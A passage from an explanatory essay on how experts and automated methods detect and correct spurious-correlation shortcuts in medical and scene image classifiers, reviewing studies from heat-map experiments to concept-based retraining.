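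Some of the models were deliberately biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heat map for this model that highlighted areas outside the lungs and signs of age such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

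| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The clinicians lost eleven points with the biased models, and the heat maps recovered only about two of them. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected the clinicians to notice. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so most had no reason to look for a fault.

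This result is strong evidence against the assumption that medical knowledge is enough to notice a fault. But the clinicians' task was to diagnose patients, and the study measured their accuracy. Some may have found the heat map odd and still let the prediction influence them. An auditor who looks only for faults and sees hundreds of explanations is more likely to notice one than a busy doctor who sees a handful. The participants were also not radiologists. The Hospitalist lists this focus on clinicians who make treatment decisions as a limitation, along with the use of an online survey.

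According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers also thought text might describe a model's behaviour better than images do. A rule such as "pneumonia if the bones are thin" would be harder to misread than a coloured highlight over the collarbones. But clinicians might not object to the rule, because pneumonia is more common in old age.

### Dermatologists comparing generated pictures

Dermatologists had more success in an audit of five skin cancer classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. DeGrave, who also led the study of COVID-19 detectors, designed the audit with Cai and other colleagues so that nobody had to suspect a fault in advance. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* reports the audit, and later appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative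 AI* (2023).

For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to make two altered versions of a skin lesion photograph, one that the classifier would rate benign and one that it would rate malignant. Both had to stay realistic and close to the original. The training allowed the generator to change a feature only if the change moved the classifier's output in the intended direction, so differences between the two versions are evidence of which features the classifier uses.

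Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They first said which picture looked more like a melanoma, then described in their own words every difference they could see. The researchers counted these remarks over thousands of pictures.

The most frequent difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But many differences involved the skin around the lesion, such as hair, brown spots, grooves and an overall pink tint. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42% of the pairs of images taken with a skin microscope. The researchers confirmed this finding by shifting the colours of all 20,260 original microscope images. Pinker images got more benign answers from one classifier and more malignant answers from another. A change of lighting or camera settings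 could therefore alter a diagnosis.

Darker background skin was also associated with "malignant" predictions, most noticeably for a classifier trained only on pictures of light skin. The generator may have mixed up skin tone and lighting, so DeGrave and colleagues can't say which one the classifier responds to, but either would be worrying for patients with dark skin. They stress that the dermatologists noticed this pattern without being told to look for it.

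This study comes closest of all the expert studies to what advocates of readable rules promise. Its design probably explains much of the difference from the JAMA study. Deciding whether to trust a classifier requires a reader to imagine what might be wrong with it, whereas the dermatologists only had to describe how two pictures differed, and the researchers found the pattern by counting. Medical knowledge was essential for recognising an irregular network of pigment and for judging which differences a doctor would consider relevant, but less important for seeing that one picture was pinker.

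Nobody knows how many faults the dermatologists missed, because the classifiers' real faults were unknown and the researchers didn't plant any. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that people may overlook peculiar patterns that only a machine would use. The method also gives little information about features that are rare in the pictures, such as patches.

Other researchers have since combined generated images with expert review. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a Google project in which experts from several fields interpret the visual cues behind a model's predictions. In a 2025 study of eye scans, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, ophthalmologists could hardly tell generated images from real ones. Realistic images are more useful for an audit, but the ophthalmologists were judging realism and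 had no hidden fault to find.

Recent work on heat maps gives little reason to expect better results than in the JAMA study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, a further gain that was not statistically significant. In another, 118 non-experts understood generated comparison images better than heat maps and also trusted them more, though more trust is not clearly an advantage for an auditor.

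### How people read rules

Rules should be easier to check than heat maps because they are already in words. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how well people follow rules. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, such as an alien that wanted spices or vegetables when it was calm. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a given recommendation, or decide whether a recommendation would still be right after one fact changed.

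The researchers varied the rule-sets from 2 to 10 lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer. Each new concept, which the rules defined once and then referred to by name, added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out wherever it occurred instead of naming it. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on how often people were right, but people made more mistakes on questions where they had to work out the effect of a changed fact.

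This supports using rule-set size as a rough guide to readability, but suggests that size leaves out the most important part. NeSyFOLD's exceptions, such as "ab1", are also named concepts, and counting predicates doesn't measure the work of tracing them. Auditors also have to ask the kind of question that people found hardest, such as what the classifier would do if the husky were standing on snow.

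However, Lage and colleagues invented the aliens so that participants could not use outside knowledge. An expert looking for a bias has to use it, by comparing each rule with what is known about wolves or lungs. People can follow a faulty rule perfectly without noticing the fault. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment on a related problem, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people simple models of house prices. The participants found it hard to spot the models' mistakes even though they could see the weight of every feature.

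Cognitive biases might cause readers to miss a fault. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, list twenty that could distort how people read rules. Confirmation bias would lead readers to pick out the rules that fit what they already believe, so a radiologist who finds three sensible rules about cloudy lungs may pass quickly over the fourth. The primacy effect, the tendency to give most weight to whatever comes first, would make a rare shortcut near the bottom of a rule set even easier to miss.

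A third habit is to judge how likely something is by how well it matches a mental image. In one experiment, psychologists described a politically active woman called Linda, and 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The same habit could make the rule "wolf if snow" seem right to the readers who are supposed to object to it, because many people picture wolves in snow.

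Readers can also misunderstand the rules. In one experiment that Kliegr and colleagues describe, about a quarter of participants took "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" to include anyone who was either one. Someone who read "bathtub and no bed" that way would think the rule applied to far more pictures than it does.

As a simple remedy, Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving numbers as counts, such as "80 of the 100 films that match this rule", because people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages. The published NeSyFOLD rule-sets include neither. With counts, a reader would have reason to take a strange rule seriously if it had been used to classify 900 pictures, and could ignore it if it had been used for only three. But Kliegr and colleagues based their advice on findings from general psychology that they did not test on people reading rules, and they call for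 experiments that do.

None of these studies tested domain experts on rule-sets with hidden faults. The dermatologists compared pictures, the clinicians saw heat maps, and the people who read rules were members of the public with no fault to find. A direct test could adapt the design used by Adebayo and colleagues. Researchers would plant a shortcut in a set of X-rays, train a network on them, extract its rules, and give those rules to radiologists, warning only some of them beforehand. Other radiologists would get rules from a network trained without the shortcut, to show how often experts raise false alarms.

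### Signals that no expert can see

Even a perfect reviewer would miss a fault that depends on something people can't perceive. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which human experts cannot do. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks distinguished Black patients from others with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. They did almost as well on X-rays from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

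The researchers tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body mass index predicted it hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases gave an AUC of at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, which removes information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.94 or higher. Blanking out any one ninth of the picture also made almost no difference. The networks still predicted race well after the researchers filtered the X-rays until radiologists could no longer tell that they were X-rays.

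Five radiologists examined heat maps for the networks, but no region consistently explained the predictions. When the researchers covered the highlighted areas, the AUC stayed above 0.86.

Networks can pick up information about a patient's race without anyone intending it. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new last layer to predict race from its internal features. For Black patients, this gave an AUC of 0.86. The features therefore contain information about race, but the network may not use it to diagnose disease. The researchers warn that if a network did use it and misdiagnosed all Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the images.

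Readable rules wouldn't help here, because a filter that responded to the signal would probably get an ordinary label such as "rib" or "lung". The dermatologists' method might fail too, since it relies on people seeing how two pictures differ. Someone who knows each patient's recorded race can still compare error rates between groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with skin type. But radiologists don't usually have that information when they read an X-ray, so an auditor would have to ask for it.

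## When does a surprising rule count as a bias?

An expert who notices a strange rule still has to decide whether it describes a fault. The rule "wolf if snow" shows that snow helped to predict the label in the training pictures, but not why wolves and snow appeared together. The expert has to find that out from evidence outside the rule-set.

Researchers don't agree on what makes a correlation spurious. Statisticians use the term for a correlation that arises by chance or because a third factor causes both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition. 44% called a correlation spurious if it fails on new data, 36% if it is irrelevant to the task, 28% if it is harmful and 18% if a person would not use it. Some papers used several of these criteria.

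The reasons can conflict. The rule that recognises desert roads by the sky is neither relevant nor human-like in this sense, but it may hold on new pictures and seems unlikely to harm anyone. The statistical definition doesn't settle such cases, because a correlation without a direct cause can still be dependable. In Bell and Wang's example, tides don't cause moonlight, but one helps predict the other because both depend on the moon's phase.

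### Four reasons a feature can predict a class

Sometimes a surprising rule relies on a real characteristic of the class. One classifier that Lang and Cole-Lewis describe detected cataracts partly from spokes running from the edge of the lens towards its centre, which eye doctors also look for. A rule based on such a feature can be too narrow, as when a rule for recognising bathrooms requires a bathtub, but the feature is still sound evidence.

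Other features are context that usually accompanies the class. An ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, shows an angler posing with the catch. Whether the angler is legitimate evidence depends on what the classifier is for. Someone sorting holiday photographs might accept the angler as evidence, but it would be useless at a fish market. Some researchers call flowers a spurious feature for insects because a flower is not part of an insect, although insects visit flowers.

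The way images are collected can also make a feature predict a class. Lang and Cole-Lewis describe a classifier that used photographs of the eye to estimate whether a patient's blood sugar was poorly controlled. A thicker pale ring around the cornea made the classifier less likely to predict poor control. This was surprising, because the ring comes with age and blood sugar tends to rise with age. The expert panel suspected that the cause was the source of the photographs, a screening programme for people with diabetes that refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who remained would then be unusually healthy. Like the asthma rule, the pattern would be real in these records but would mislead if applied to other patients.

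Finally, the feature may be a real sign that experts don't know yet. The same classifier gave higher estimates to patients with paler eyelid edges. The panel thought the paleness might reflect disease in the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes, but further research would have to confirm this. Reviewers who accepted only established signs would reject the eyelid feature, but accepting anything that looked medical would probably have meant accepting the ring too.

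### Signs that doctors had not been using

Breast cancer provides a well-documented example of an unfamiliar sign. Pathologists grade these tumours by three features of the cancer cells, using a scheme that dates back to 1928. In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) used a program to measure 6,642 features of microscope images, including features of the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells. They trained a model on images from 248 Dutch patients to predict whether a patient would be alive after five years. The model was a weighted sum of the features, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero.

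Eleven features contributed reliably, and three of them described the stroma. Those three alone predicted survival among 286 patients at a hospital in Vancouver. Beck and colleagues concluded that they predicted survival better than the eight features of the cancer cells. The evidence for that ranking is weak, since it relies mostly on comparing two significance levels (0.004 and 0.02), but the stroma clearly held information that the grading scheme did not use.

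A reviewer in 2011 could have raised some good objections to the finding. The program that separated cancer cells from stroma had learned partly from Vancouver images, though from different patients. When the researchers trained it only on Dutch images, the model no longer predicted survival significantly in Vancouver. Two samples from the same patient also received the same risk category only 69% of the time. Later work makes the finding more convincing. *A population-level computational histologic signature for invasive breast cancer prognosis* (2023) describes a scoring system that predicted survival better than pathologists did in three independent groups of patients, largely because of stromal and immune features.

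Similarly, *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021) describes a network whose high-risk predictions were associated with a pattern of tumour and fat. The researchers could only guess at the reason, with suggestions including obesity and inflammatory bowel disease. In the same year, pathologists in Germany published a study of an overlapping sign, in which cancer cells directly touch fat. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined results from 5,932 patients and found that those with the sign died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for factors such as the cancer's stage. All six studies they combined used existing records, and Reitsam had co-written at least three of them. But the results agreed closely across hospitals,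 and *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) also links the sign to high-risk predictions in a study of more than 4,000 patients.

None of these researchers asked an expert to approve the features as rules, so we can only guess how a reviewer would have reacted. But in 2010, a rule that predicted death from the tissue around a tumour could easily have looked like "wolf if snow", as if the classifier were using the background instead of the cancer.

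### A hand-made list of undesired concepts

Padalkar and colleagues had to draw this line themselves when they set out to correct biases in networks trained on scenes. For each class, they listed concepts that the rules should and should not use as positive evidence:

| Class | Desired | Undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | toilet, sink | floor, wall |
| Bedroom | bed | floor, wall |
| Kitchen | sink, range, work surface | cabinet, wall |
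| Driveway | house | building, sky |
| Forest road | tree | building, sky |
| Desert road | sand, ground, desert | building, sky |
| Highway | road | tree, sky |
| Street | building | tree, sky |

They drew up the list by hand, without outside experts, and give no reasons for individual entries. In general, they want concepts that people find intuitive and that may represent the class better. They also argue that a network's chosen concepts may fail on pictures from other sources, such as those taken from another angle or in different weather. In Bell and Wang's terms, they appeal both to how people see and to what holds on new data. Only the second is a testable prediction, and they did not test it on pictures from another source.

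The argument about new data works fairly well for the sky, which changes with the weather and the camera angle. It's less clear why walls are undesired for bathrooms, since the "wall" filters in bathroom rules probably respond to tiles, which are good evidence of a bathroom.

Other entries are hard to reconcile. The list rejects cabinets as evidence for kitchens, presumably because other rooms have them too, but it accepts a sink for both kitchens and bathrooms. For driveways, it rejects buildings but accepts houses, so the verdict on a filter depends on which word the annotators used. Padalkar and colleagues also describe "road" as undesired for streets in their worked example, but the list names only sky and trees.

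These choices affect how biased a network appears. By this list, the original rules for bathrooms and bedrooms used an undesired concept for 11% of the training pictures they classified. With kitchens added, the share was 66%. Some of that increase probably comes from counting cabinets as undesired, since the extracted kitchen rules often rely on them.

"Undesired" is a fair word for such a list, because the choice of concepts reflects someone's preference. The stakes would be higher in the medical use that Padalkar and colleagues propose, where a doctor would pick out undesired concepts from the rules for "malignant". A doctor who knew only the standard grading scheme might have put the stroma on that list. Padalkar and colleagues warn that rejecting an essential concept, such as the bed in a bedroom, could reduce accuracy, but a reviewer can't recognise a concept as essential if nobody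 yet knows that it matters.

### Which dataset biases a rule can display

Knowing how image collections go wrong can help a reviewer guess where a strange rule came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a program to identify which of 12 well-known collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, so each collection had a recognisable character. When they trained programs to find pictures containing cars, average precision was 53% on the collection used for training and 27.5% on the others.

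They describe four kinds of bias. One is selection bias, where a collection over-represents certain kinds of picture. ImageNet's cars, for example, included many racing cars. A rule-set could reveal this if its rule for "car" mentioned a spoiler or a racetrack. But it would not list the missing family cars, so the reader would have to think of them.

Capture bias, which Padalkar and colleagues call framing bias, comes from how people take photographs. Torralba and Efros found that an internet search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. A network trained on those pictures might fail on mugs that face the other way, even though the rule "mug if handle" would look perfect. NeSyFOLD's rules are especially unlikely to reveal this bias, because they discard the position of each filter's response and use labels for objects rather than directions.

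Negative-set bias concerns the pictures that do not show the class. If every boat in a collection is on water and no other picture shows water, a program can find boats by detecting water. Rules are good at exposing this because "boat if water" is easy to read and question. The remedy is to add pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats.

Label bias arises when categories are poorly defined or annotators disagree, so that one person writes "grass" and another "lawn". The rules for those two classes might then be almost identical, or full of exceptions, and a reader could suspect the labels. But if everyone makes the same mistake, the rules will show no sign of it. Suppose the annotators had called every coyote a wolf. The extracted rule might be "wolf if grey fur and pointed ears", which looks sensible, and it would score well on the test pictures because they carry the same wrong labels.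 Only someone who looked at the pictures and knew the animals could find the error.

### What removing a spurious feature can cost

Even when everyone agrees that a feature is spurious, a classifier may do worse without it. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, explain this with a small example. The right answer depends equally on two features, and the spurious feature is a mixture of the same two:

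$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. The model learns the smallest weights that fit, measured by the sum of their squares. Without *s*, it learns to predict $2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$, which it has never seen vary. With *s*, it can use smaller weights by splitting the work, and predicts

$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

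If *α* is close to 2, the spurious feature happens to give $z_2$ nearly the right weight, so removing it makes the predictions worse, but removing it helps if *α* is negative. The effect therefore depends on which features vary among the people or pictures the model is later used on.

Khani and Liang found a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities. They trained a network on 1,000 labelled pictures to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. One version received the photograph and a label for earrings, and the other only the photograph.

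| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with label | Accuracy without label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by only one point, but it rose by 26 points for people wearing only earrings and fell by 11 points for people wearing both. An expert who recommends removing a feature is therefore also choosing between groups, and the rule-set doesn't show how large each group is.

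Removing one spurious feature can also make a model depend more on another. When Khani and Liang withheld a label for hair colour but kept the one for earrings, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37% to 33%.

The harm may be smaller in a well-trained classifier. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, the gap between the two versions shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang also recovered most of the lost accuracy on the celebrity photographs. They used the first version to label 50,000 more pictures, then trained a new classifier on its predictions. The new classifier reached 83.2% accuracy without the earrings label.

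### What to check beyond the rule

One of Lang and Cole-Lewis's classifiers used eye photographs to estimate how likely a patient was to have low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. Thicker eyeliner raised the estimate. A rule such as "low haemoglobin if eyeliner" would surprise a doctor.

The reviewer should check whether the link holds where people will use the classifier. No link holds in every possible collection of pictures, and Bell and Wang note that researchers who demand a link that generalises rarely specify which pictures it should generalise to. A clinic that asks patients to remove their make-up would be a useful place to test a link based on make-up.

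The reviewer also needs to know what produced the link. The panel noted that low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and that eyeliner also raised the classifier's estimate that the patient was female. Eyeliner was therefore probably a proxy for sex. The panel included social scientists and engineers as well as doctors, because a medical specialist might mistake a social pattern for a biological one. For chest X-rays, the panel suspected that image exposure predicted "abnormal" because hospitals often use portable machines for their sickest patients. If so, a possible remedy is to train separate classifiers for portable and standard X-rays.

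Lastly, someone has to work out who is harmed when the link fails. Here, the classifier would be more likely to miss anaemia in men and in women who don't wear eyeliner. Comparing error rates for these groups would show how serious the problem is.

A feature can pass one of these checks and fail another. A classifier that relies on chest drains may do well at every hospital but badly on untreated patients. Fat touching a bowel tumour has also predicted the outcome at several hospitals, but its biology is only partly understood. A reviewer could reasonably keep that feature while researchers look for the cause, provided that someone also checks how often the classifier wrongly predicts a good outcome for patients whose tumours don't touch fat.

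## Does finding a bias lead to a better classifier?

After a reviewer rejects the rule "wolf if snow", engineers still have to retrain the network, delete part of it or add training pictures, and any of these can fail. The overall test score is a poor guide to whether a repair has worked, since a detector that responds only to snow can score 95%. A better measure is the average accuracy over four groups: wolves on snow, wolves elsewhere, huskies on snow and huskies elsewhere. The snow detector scores 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% on these, which averages 50%. A successful repair should raise that average, even if the overall score drops a little.

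### Pushing filters away from the sky

Padalkar and colleagues built NeSyBiCor to correct a network once somebody has listed its undesired concepts, such as the sky for desert roads. The program first turns each concept into a vector, a list of numbers that training can use. For "sky", it takes the filters that have "sky" in their labels and count towards "desert road" in the extracted rules. For each filter, it finds the ten training pictures with the strongest responses, converts their feature maps to vectors and averages them. It then averages the results across all the sky filters to get the vector for "sky".

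NeSyBiCor then retrains the network for 50 rounds. If $r_{ij}$ is the feature map of filter *j* on picture *i*, *B* the set of undesired concept vectors and *G* the set of desired ones, the penalty that Padalkar and colleagues add to the usual classification error is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big[\lambda_B\sum_{b\in B}\cos(r_{ij}, r_b)-\lambda_G\sum_{g\in G}\cos(r_{ij}, r_g)\Big].$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The penalty shrinks as filters become less like the undesired concepts and more like the desired ones. With $\lambda_B = 0.05$ and $\lambda_G = 0.001$, becoming less like the sky is weighted 50 times as heavily as becoming more like the ground.

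A network can avoid the penalty by learning a new version of the same cue. Once its filters stop responding to clear sky, for example, one of them may start responding to dense clouds. So every five rounds, NeSyBiCor extracts a new rule-set, recomputes the concept vectors and averages them with the old ones. A concept has a vector only if a filter in the rules is labelled with that concept, so the method can't push filters towards sand if sand isn't in any rule.

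The vectors are also limited because a feature map records how strongly a filter responds at each place in the picture. The penalty therefore compares where filters respond, not what they respond to. In a two-by-two feature map, a sky filter that responds only along the top has the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). A filter that responds to treetops along the top has the same vector and gets the full penalty, while one that responds to sky reflected in a lake might have the vector (0, 0, 1, 1) and get no penalty.

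Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on six sets of scenes, using their own list of desired and undesired concepts. The table shows the results before and after correction. The first column of numbers gives the share of training pictures that the rules classified using an undesired concept.

| Task | Undesired concept used | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, street | 46% → 0% | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% |
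| Desert road, highway | 46% → 36% | 86% → 86% | 91% → 77% |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 11% → 0% | 92% → 93% | 92% → 88% |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 66% → 47% | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 36% → 1% | 91% → 93% | 93% → 86% |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 67% → 29% | 79% → 74% | 82% → 78% |
| Average | 45% → 19% | 89% → 87% | 90% → 83% |

The first task was the clearest success. The rule that recognised desert roads by the sky disappeared, a filter labelled "ground1_road1" replaced it, and accuracy stayed the same. The rules also shrank from 29 predicates to 10 on average. The second task went less well. The sky and other undesired concepts still helped classify 36% of the pictures, and the share that the rules classified using a desired concept fell from 47% to 29%. The rules classified the remaining third using concepts on neither list.

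These percentages depend on the filters' labels, so they can fall when a filter's label changes even if the filter still responds to the same thing. The comparison is also with the original network, not one given 50 more rounds of ordinary training, so some of the change may come from the extra training rather than the penalty.

### What the loss of fidelity means

Before the correction, the rules and the network classified 10% of the test pictures differently on average. Afterwards the average was 17%, and for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens the figure rose from 13% to 26%. The corrected rules therefore describe less of what the network does, so they are less useful to a hospital that keeps the network and reads the rules to check it.

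Part of the bias may have shifted to filters that don't appear in the rules. The corrected rules use between six and seven different filters on average, down from 18 or 19, but the network's last layers still receive the output of every filter. A filter could respond to the sky too weakly or irregularly to appear in a rule and still influence the network's answer. Padalkar and colleagues counted undesired concepts only in the rules, so their results don't show whether this happened.

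Retraining may also have made the network itself less accurate. The results don't include the retrained network's accuracy, but the other figures show that it is at most 93% for desert roads, forest roads and streets. The new rules are right on 93% of these pictures but agree with the network on only 86%, so on at least 7% the rules are right and the network is wrong. The network that Padalkar and colleagues trained on the same three classes for NeSyFOLD scored 96%.

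A small loss would be worth accepting if the corrected classifier did better on pictures from elsewhere, but Padalkar and colleagues tested it only on the original collection. Photographs of desert roads with little sky would have tested the correction directly. Their experiment therefore shows that a reviewer's list of concepts can change the rules, but not that the change improves the classifier.

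### One rule from a user

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) tested a correction on pictures where the misleading link no longer held. They used computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, divided into three classes. Every scene in the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training pictures but can be any colour in the test set. The second class has a similar misleading link involving a metal sphere, and the third has none.

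An ordinary convolutional network correctly classified 99.6% of held-back pictures with the same misleading correlations as its training pictures, but only 70.3% of test pictures without them. Retraining it to make its heat maps highlight the relevant objects raised the test score to only 70.8%. A heat map can direct a network to a cube, but it can't separate the cube's colour from its shape, because both are in the same place.

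Stammer and colleagues' own model first turns a scene into a table that lists the shape, size, material and colour of each object, and then classifies the scene from the table. A user can correct this model with one instruction, "never use grey", that applies to every picture. To enforce it, the researchers used a penalty called "right for the right reasons". If $x_{ni}$ is entry *i* in the table for picture *n*, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class *k*, the penalty is

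$$\lambda\sum_{n,i}\Big(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

where $A_{ni}$ is 1 for entries the user has ruled out and 0 for the rest. The derivative measures how much the model's output changes when an entry changes slightly, so the penalty is large if the output depends on whether an object is grey.

With this one rule, accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Perhaps the model had used greyness to keep other scenes out of the first class and had no other cue for doing so. Khani and Liang found a similar trade-off when they removed earrings as a cue for lipstick.

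More detailed feedback worked better, with average accuracy reaching 91.3% when the researchers supplied the correct rule for each class. That experiment used a different penalty, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that reviewers should say what the model should use as well as what it should ignore.

The researchers simulated the feedback in both experiments, with no real users. They had also used scenes with known colours and shapes to train the part of the model that fills in the table, so "grey" in their table is a far more reliable label than "sky" in an extracted rule.

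### Deleting the shortcut

In some interpretable models, engineers can remove a shortcut without retraining. If a PIP-Net prototype responds to coloured patches beside a mole, setting its weights to zero guarantees that the prototype no longer affects the classification. Engineers can remove a concept from a concept bottleneck model in the same way, but the scores of other concepts may still contain information about it.

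However, deleting prototypes doesn't teach the model anything new. Without its prototypes for the emergency-room view, Nauta and colleagues' hip model detected no evidence of a fracture in many of the images taken from that view. That is better than guessing from the view, but the hospital would still need a way to diagnose those patients.

An opaque network has no single weight for a ruler or a patch, so engineers have to find the shortcut inside the network before they can correct it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step procedure called Reveal2Revise: reveal the bias, model it, revise the network and evaluate it again.

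A program groups pictures or neurons by how the network uses them, and people inspect the unusual groups for biases. In a network that detects melanoma, this revealed rulers, hair and the black circle around pictures taken through a microscope. An unusual group may instead reflect sound medical reasoning that the network rarely uses, so Pahde and colleagues want developers and medical experts to judge the groups together.

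To model a bias, the program finds a direction *h* in the network's internal features that separates pictures with a ruler from pictures without one. If *a*(*x*) is the list of features for picture *x*, its score is

$$s = h \cdot a(x).$$

A person checks the pictures with the highest scores and corrects any wrong labels, and the program then recomputes the direction. This saves a lot of searching. It also revealed pictures with rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

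One way to revise the network is to give every picture the same amount of "ruler". Delzer and Bender, who included this method in their 2026 comparison, write it as a projection. If *v* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *z* is the average feature list of pictures without a ruler, the new features are

$$a' = a - v\,(v\cdot a) + v\,(v\cdot z).$$

For example, suppose there are two features and only the second represents rulers, so *v* is (0, 1). If a picture has the features (3, 5) and the average picture without a ruler has (2, 1), the result is (3, 1). The first feature keeps its value, and the second changes to the average for pictures without a ruler.

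In real networks, these directions are rarely fully separate. If the direction for rulers overlaps with one for the colour of the lesion, removing the first damages the second, an effect Pahde and colleagues call "collateral damage". A more cautious version applies the correction only to pictures that seem to contain the artefact. Pahde and colleagues tested it with artefacts they had inserted into one class of training pictures. The table gives the corrected networks' accuracy on test pictures without the artefact and on those where it had been added to every class.

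| Images | Inserted artefact | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Black microscope circle | 87% | 60% |
| Digestive tract | Timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| Chest X-rays | Extra brightness | 81% | 76% |

Pahde and colleagues report that all the corrections they tried improved accuracy on pictures with the artefact. But after one of these corrections, the inserted circle still lowered the skin network's accuracy by 27 points, even though the researchers knew exactly what they had added and where. Engineers who find a real shortcut should therefore expect to retest the network after each repair.

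### Describing the class instead of the fault

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues try to find a classifier's faults without relying on a reviewer to spot them. They ask for a short description of each class and use a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to search for the faults.

Their method starts with the training pictures the classifier is most confident about, because shortcuts tend to make classifiers confident. On knee X-rays with planted hospital tags, 56% of the pictures chosen this way contained a tag, compared with 25% of a random sample. The method then divides each heat map into regions, and the vision-language model flags regions as unrelated to the class, based on the class description. Finally, the researchers retrain the classifier with a penalty on the pixels in those regions, the same kind of penalty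 that Stammer and colleagues used.

In the knee experiment, half of the healthy knees in the training set had a tag but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did. The classifier therefore did worst on arthritic knees with a tag. The correction raised accuracy on the worst group by 16 percentage points without lowering overall accuracy. It also improved results for the worst group in photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared beside half of the benign lesions but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones.

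The result depends on how well the vision-language model judges the regions. In the knee X-rays, 87% of the regions GPT-4o rejected contained part of a tag, and the gain was 16 points. With the later GPT-5, the share rose to 100% and the gain to 20 points. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the share fell to 42% and the gain to 9 points.

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging to answer 26 questions. The participants agreed with the program's choice of irrelevant regions in 88% of cases and with its reasoning in 87%. In 86% of cases, they thought the classifier's heat maps matched their expectations better after the correction. The survey tested whether the program's judgements seemed sensible to people who weren't doctors, and it didn't require them to discover a fault themselves.

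The method could remove shortcuts that no reviewer would notice. In the skin photographs, the program rejected nearly everything outside the lesion, including faint shadows and reflections that nobody had described. But it could also remove real evidence that the description leaves out, such as the tissue around a breast tumour. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that the line between relevant and spurious features isn't always clear, and that experts may find it hard to put what they know into words.

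### Which repairs work when pictures are scarce

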